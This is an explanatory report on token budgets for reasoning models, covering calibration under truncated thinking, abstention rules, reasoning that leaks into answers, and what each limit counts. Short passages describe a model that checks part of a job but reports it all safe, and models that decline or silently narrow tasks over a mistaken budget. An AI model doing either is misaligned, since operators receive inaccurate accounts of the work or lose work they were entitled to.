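Stated confidence is easier to test than honesty, because researchers can compare it with how often the answers are right. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). One of their measures, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy:

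calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 (75%) right. It states 65% confidence for the other 40 and gets 26 (65%) right. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

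Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count may be wrong, because the published figures for two of the models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six sets.

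They also cut each response off at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, then forced an answer and recorded the stated confidence. They used factual questions from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, on which accuracy changes little with reasoning. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as more of the thinking was kept, but the non-reasoning models showed no such improvement.

For the middle row of the results for DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another model removed the alternatives and changes of direction from the reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

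| Reasoning available | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 45.7% | 0.359 |
| Supporting steps only | 73.1% | 0.161 | 50.0% | 0.341 |
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 49.1% | 0.195 |

Ending the thinking at the start lowered accuracy by only about three points, but it more than tripled the calibration error on TriviaQA and nearly doubled it on NonambigQA. An operator who measured only accuracy on these questions would have missed the rise in calibration error.

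The middle row suggests why. When the model read only the steps that supported its answer, it was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning at all. The model seems to judge how sure it should be by considering alternatives, and cutting its reasoning off can stop it before it has considered any.

Training for brevity could cause the same problem, since L1's short outputs seemed to contain less self-checking. However, Aggarwal and Welleck didn't measure confidence. The confidently wrong answers that Carlon and colleagues saw at low effort came from runs that ended without being cut off.

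Yoon and colleagues cut each response after a certain proportion of its length. A fixed token limit would mainly cut long responses, which are probably the ones where the model was least certain. They also tested midway cuts only on factual questions. Cutting reasoning off lowers accuracy much more on hard mathematics, where calibration would depend on whether stated confidence also fell.

When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" at the end of the reasoning and let the models continue, calibration didn't consistently improve. Even with full reasoning, the models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

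### Two studies that link thinking to overconfidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about longer reasoning in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They used 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the label and asked a model to guess it. They scored the levels from 0 to 3 and called a model overconfident if its average guess was above the average of the actual labels.

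Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses about climate statements were 6% too high with a thinking budget of zero and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about how strongly the evidence links various substances and exposures to cancer, its guesses went from 15.6% too high to 35.6% too high at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0%, then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and was back at 41.7% at the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens.

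"Overconfident" here describes the model's estimate of how sure climate scientists are, not how sure the model is of its own answer. A model that guessed "very high" would count as overconfident even if it gave that guess only a 40% chance of being right, and it had no way to express that doubt.

Lacombe and colleagues also report the token budgets they requested, not the tokens the model used, so it is unclear how much the model reasoned at each budget. If its thinking levelled off as it did in *TimeStampEval*, much of the upper range compares nearly equal amounts of thinking. The increases in overconfidence they quantify come from budgets under 400 tokens, so they are weak evidence about long reasoning.

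Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, did ask a model how confident it was in its own answers. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and set the amount of reasoning through the prompt, from a direct answer to a full solution with several approaches and checks. They argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident, but their results mostly point the other way:

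| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The model was best calibrated on both measures at the heaviest reasoning level. Its average stated confidence, calculated by adding accuracy to the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 95% to 99% at every level, so the gap changed mainly because accuracy did.

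The two reported figures also can't both be right. Under the definitions that Hiremath and Hiremath give, the calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. A gap of 49.3 points therefore requires a calibration error of at least 0.493, but the reported error is 0.044. This inconsistency and the small number of questions make the study poor evidence for either side.

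| Study | What the model rated | How the amount of thinking varied | Result with more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Confidence in its own answer | Cuts at measured shares of the full length | Better calibrated |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Scientists' confidence in a statement | Requested token budgets | Guesses too high |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Confidence in its own answer | Wording of the prompt | Mixed, but best at the heaviest level |

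The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Only Yoon and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning and asked how sure it was of its answer, so their result is the most useful to an operator who cuts reasoning off. It suggests that stopping reasoning early makes models more overconfident on factual questions.

### When the model can read that its budget is too small

A forced stop comes without warning unless the operator adds one. If the model sees a budget in the prompt or a running countdown, it can change its plan or tell the user that the budget is too tight. Anthropic warns that Claude may decline a task, narrow it or stop early when its task budget is clearly too small.

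When a budget is too small for the task, the model's honesty depends on what it tells the user about the work it did. Suppose an operator asks for a security check of 40 files with a budget that covers about 12. A model that checks 12 and lists the 28 it didn't reach is honest and useful. One that declines and explains that the budget is too small is also honest, though it could have done some of the work. One that checks 12 files and reports that the project is safe misleads the operator, even if it found no fault in those 12.

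A model can also be sincere but wrong when it declines a task for lack of tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that small models often misjudged the length of text they had already written, and the length of work not yet started is presumably harder to judge. An error in the token countdown can also cause Claude to stop when it still has tokens left.

Operators can check whether a model wrongly declined tasks by running them again without a budget. If a task then takes fewer tokens than the original budget allowed, the model was wrong to decline it. Someone has to compare the result with the original request to find work that the model narrowed without saying so, since the response may look complete.

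### Unfinished responses that look like better behavior

A cap on total output can produce responses that look like restraint but contain no decision. In Jo's first run of the car-wash test, which capped output at 1,024 tokens, the model with thinking on recommended walking in 45% to 95% of runs, depending on the system prompt. Thinking seemed to reduce this error.

Jo then read the 35 thinking runs that contained no recommendation. In 31 of them, the cap had cut the model off while it was still thinking. In the other four, the model did not commit to an answer. When Jo repeated the thinking runs with 4,096 tokens, every run finished, and the rate of wrong recommendations was 85% to 100%, the same range as without thinking. The apparent benefit of thinking had come from counting unfinished runs as runs without the error.

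The size of this distortion is easy to calculate:

measured rate = true rate among finished runs × share of runs that finish

If 95% of finished runs are wrong and 30% of runs never finish, the measured rate of wrong answers is 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. Similarly, in a test of deception, a model that deceives in half of its finished answers but runs out of tokens 40% of the time could appear to deceive in only 30% of cases.

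Dropping the unfinished runs doesn't always fix the problem, because they may differ from the finished ones. Nine of the ten correct recommendations in Jo's final results came from runs with thinking on, after long deliberation. A low cap could leave those runs unfinished, and dropping them would make the model look worse than it is. Reporting unfinished runs separately and repeating them with a larger thinking budget is safer.

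Discarding responses can also make a model look overconfident. Hiremath and Hiremath could use only 574 of their 1,368 responses. They excluded the others for reasons including truncation, refusal and confidence expressed in words instead of a number. A model probably hedges more when it is unsure, so excluding hedged answers would raise the measured average confidence.

### Giving no answer instead of a forced guess

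An operator who has to stop a run doesn't have to demand an answer from it. Suppose a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a guess is worth giving only when

p > 2 × (1 − p)

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, the user is better off with a message that the system found no reliable answer.

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) developed a rule for stopping a run based on a confidence score. After each passage of reasoning, their software prompts a trial answer and calculates the score, for example from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the score is above an upper threshold, the software stops the thinking and gives the answer. If it is below a lower threshold, the software stops without answering because the model seems unlikely to succeed.

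The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to become more confident on a schedule. After *n* tokens of a budget *B*, the score has to exceed

l + (u − l) / (1 + e<sup>−c(n − sB)</sup>)

Here *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, *c* sets how steeply it rises, and *s* sets the point in the budget where it is halfway between them. With an invented budget of 10,000 tokens and *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the model needs a score above 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000. The two thresholds nearly meet by the end of the budget, which leaves few runs that need a forced guess.

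The operator sets a maximum acceptable rate for each of two mistakes: giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and abandoning a run that would have reached the right one. The software then uses questions with known answers to find thresholds that meet those limits, adding a safety margin because the sample is small. In a test on AIME problems that used 50 such questions to set the thresholds, error rates on new problems consistently stayed below the limits with the margin but often exceeded them without it.

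The lower threshold helped most when many problems were too hard for the model. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on mixes of problems it could and couldn't solve with its full budget. When three-quarters were solvable, the upper threshold accounted for most of the token savings. When half or more were unsolvable, the model's confidence in many runs never rose high enough to stop, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

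Every abandoned run was scored as wrong, so the accuracy figures don't reflect the benefit of withholding a bad guess. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one would value the method more than those figures suggest.

The rule works less well when new questions differ from the ones used to set its thresholds. Thresholds chosen on problems with short reasoning, particularly the lower threshold, were less effective on problems with long reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and science, and they note that existing confidence scores don't suit tasks with less structured answers. The rule also can't detect when a model is confidently wrong. If Qwen3-8B gave "walk" a high enough score on the car-wash question, it would reach the upper threshold, stop thinking, and give the wrong answer sooner.

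## Does a limit on thinking tokens limit the computation?

A model can do work outside its thinking section. It can keep reasoning in its answer, start reasoning again after each tool result, and do calculations inside the network that it never writes down. A limit that counts only thinking tokens leaves much of this work unrestricted, whether software enforces the limit or the model has learned to keep to it.

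### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, found that a model may keep correcting itself after the software prompts it to answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without a thinking mode, to imitate 525 long reasoning examples from a later version of the s1 training set, and tested it on the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. The software allowed 1 to 16 stretches of thinking of up to 256 tokens each, inserted "Wait" between them, and then allowed up to 512 tokens for the answer.

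With one stretch of thinking, the output averaged 638 tokens. At most 256 of those could be thinking, so the answer averaged at least 382. In one example, about a woman who sells duck eggs, the model gave $18 as its final answer, then began to consider whether she would run out of eggs by the third day. It was still calculating when it reached the limit.

Tarunokusumo and Cunha next used reinforcement learning on 1,000 GSM8K training questions to make the model briefer. A wrong response earned −1, and a correct one earned

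reward = e<sup>−αz</sup>

where z is how many standard deviations longer the response was than the average, and α sets the strength of the length penalty. With an α of 0.2, for example, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average would earn 1.22, and one that much longer would earn 0.82. An unfinished response lost a further point. The length covered the whole output, so a token in the answer cost the model as much as a token of thinking.

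| Thinking allowed | Unfinished steps, imitation only | Unfinished steps, with reinforcement learning | Average output, imitation only | Average output, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 75.0% | 36.7% | 638 | 268 |
| 512 tokens | 79.7% | 31.4% | 851 | 401 |
| 1,024 tokens | 84.7% | 27.0% | 1,317 | 677 |
| 2,048 tokens | 87.0% | 27.4% | 2,258 | 1,319 |
| 4,096 tokens | 85.3% | 28.8% | 4,128 | 2,681 |

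Reinforcement learning shortened the output by about 42% across the five settings and raised accuracy in all of them, from 32% to 43% at the smallest budget and from 62% to 67% at the largest.

The unfinished steps include both answers that ran on too long and stretches of thinking that "Wait" interrupted before the model had given an answer. Before any of this training, the model left 27% of its steps unfinished on average, slightly fewer than the 30% after reinforcement learning. The second stage of training therefore mostly fixed a problem that the first had caused. NVIDIA saw answers lengthen in a similar way in a much larger model, and eliminated the problem by training on truncated reasoning.

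### Answers with the thinking switched off

Switching thinking off sets the thinking budget to zero, but the model may still reason in its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 with thinking off. Its answers averaged 4,062 tokens, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. A judge model found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. This is less surprising given that the prompt in the researchers' example includes an instruction to reason step by step.

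They also made a fairer comparison by training two models from the same base. The one trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens on average on MATH500 and scored 53.1%. The other, trained on a mixture of direct answers and long thinking, wrote 2,971 tokens with thinking off and scored 77.4%, so the extra text evidently helped. Developers can still shorten such answers, since a better-designed training mixture cut their length from 1,085 tokens to 585 without lowering accuracy.

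Reinforcement learning can make these answers even longer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking section kept empty throughout. On 90 AIME problems, accuracy rose from 17% to 43% while the average answer grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the model mostly recovered the reasoning it already used with thinking on, when it scored 74%. In one test, they tripled the weight changes from training. The model then wrote an end-of-thinking marker in 51% of its answers, although the software had already closed the thinking section.

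Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such gains depends on this recovered reasoning. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activations between thinking and answering directly, then reversed the shift that training had caused in that direction. Across nine trained versions of three models, they attributed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain to the shift. Reversing it made the models repeat themselves more, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but a matching shift in a random direction barely changed accuracy.

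Operators may welcome the gain in accuracy, but a model sold as answering without thinking could now cost more than twice as much per answer.

### Tool calls and further requests

When a model uses tools, its thinking is no longer a single section before the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 can think between tool calls and write visible text before and between stretches of thinking. A per-request cap restarts with each tool result.

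Limits on output also don't count the text that the model reads. In one request, according to the usage record in the forum post *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, the model read 10,766 input tokens and generated 3,072 tokens, all of them reasoning, without returning an answer. The output was only 22% of the total. Input tokens still take computation, although the model can process them in parallel, which makes each one faster than a generated token.

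An operator can enforce a limit across a whole task by keeping a running total. Suppose the limit is 50,000 generated tokens and the first three requests use 38,000. The program caps the fourth request at 12,000 and doesn't send a fifth if the fourth uses them all. Anthropic's responses don't report how much of a task budget is left, so it tells developers who want to track their usage to add it up across requests themselves. The program should also reserve some tokens for a final report.

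### Work that no token records

Every token passes through all the layers of the network, so a model does some calculation before it writes anything. Researchers can estimate how much by giving it no room to write out steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested older models that have no thinking mode on 800 questions from each of several question sets, comparing direct answers of at most 32 tokens with answers that allowed up to 2,048 tokens for written steps.

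| Model | GSM8K, 32 tokens | GSM8K, written steps | ARC-Challenge, 32 tokens | ARC-Challenge, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 95.2% |

The 32-token limit prevented most of the multi-step arithmetic but hardly affected scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Kurtulush cautions that the models may have seen those questions in training. On GSM8K, the larger model solved many more problems than the smaller one within the same limit.

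Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, controlled the number of unwritten steps more exactly. They gave models a graph in which several branches of equal length spread out from a center, and specified the endpoint of one branch. The model had to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the center, so the model has to trace the path before it answers, and a longer branch requires more steps.

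GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan up to five steps without writing them out when trained on graphs of a single depth. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to "none" and a few worked examples in the prompt, managed seven. These are the greatest depths at which each model did detectably better than guessing, so its answers may often have been wrong. Models trained to write out the steps solved graphs that needed twenty, the most the study tested.

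However, the number of steps a model can work through without writing them down isn't fixed. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps in testing, and earlier researchers got small models to plan at least 15 by training them on short and long problems together. Still, the results suggest that current models need written tokens for long chains of dependent steps, so limiting all generated text restricts what they can work out.

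That could change with a different kind of network. The experimental model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) runs the same layers repeatedly before it answers. When it had to determine whether one point in a graph could be reached from another, each repetition moved information across one link. With at least as many repetitions as links, the model was right almost every time, but with one too few it did no better than chance. To limit such a model's computation, an operator would have to limit its repetitions as well as its tokens.

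### Fewer tokens for similar accuracy

Training can also change how much reasoning each token supports. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and had it write a sequence of up to 128 of them instead of reasoning in words, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

The new tokens meant nothing at first, so the researchers trained the model on questions with written solutions. The model could use the solution when writing the new tokens, but it could use only the question and the new tokens when writing the answer, so anything useful in the solution had to pass through the new tokens. The model then practiced writing the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward strings of new tokens that led to good answers.

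These are the results for Qwen3-8B, compared with a version that received similar training but reasoned in words. The token counts include the answer.

| Question set | Accuracy, words | Tokens, words | Accuracy, new tokens | Tokens, new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

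On MATH500, the model used less than a tenth as many tokens and lost less than 2 points. Generating a new token takes about as much computation as generating an ordinary one, so the model also used less computation. But this means the effect of a token limit on a model's ability depends on the kind of tokens it reasons in. A limit of 128 reasoning tokens would cut off most reasoning in words, while the model with the new tokens could do nearly as well within it.

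The new tokens seem to carry information as well as give the model extra time to calculate. The model scored only 78.6% on MATH500 when it was given meaningless pause tokens instead, with a similar total token count. Shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

The saving was much smaller on AIME 2025. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens could come from the new vocabulary, so the answer must have taken about 3,300. On the hardest problems, the model still produced most of its tokens in the answer, where a limit on reasoning tokens would not apply.

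### What each limit counts

The available limits differ in how much of this work they include:

| Limit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced end marker | Thinking tokens in one response | The answer, the input and other requests |
| Total output cap | All generated tokens in one request | The input, tools and other requests |
| Anthropic's task budget | Thinking, tool calls, tool results and answers across a task | History that the program resends, and it is only advisory |
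| Running total in the operator's program | Generated tokens across a task, plus input if the program adds it | Computation done by the tools |
| Spending limit | Everything that the provider charges for | Work that carries no separate charge |
| Time limit | Everything that happens before the deadline | How much work runs in parallel |

Limits on money or time cover more kinds of work than limits on tokens, but neither money nor time measures computation directly. Prices can change while the amount of work stays the same. A slow server may generate only half the usual number of tokens before a deadline, and ten copies of a model running at once can do about ten times as much work as one in the same time.

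A cap on total output limits reasoning in the answer as well as in the thinking section, because it applies to every token the model generates on one request. For an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers, it also limits the computation needed to generate a response to an input of a given length. It doesn't limit the computation used to read the input, run tools or handle later requests.

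The maximum amount of computation also depends on the model. A common estimate is that generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text so far. Not counting that extra amount, a cap of 2,000 tokens allows about 32 trillion operations on a model with 8 billion parameters and 128 trillion on one with 32 billion. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so an estimate based on their total size is too high.

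A new model may also come with a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 25% more tokens, a budget of 2,000 tokens holds only as much reasoning text as 1,600 did before. An operator who switches to a larger model and keeps the old budget could therefore use more computation while allowing the model less reasoning text.
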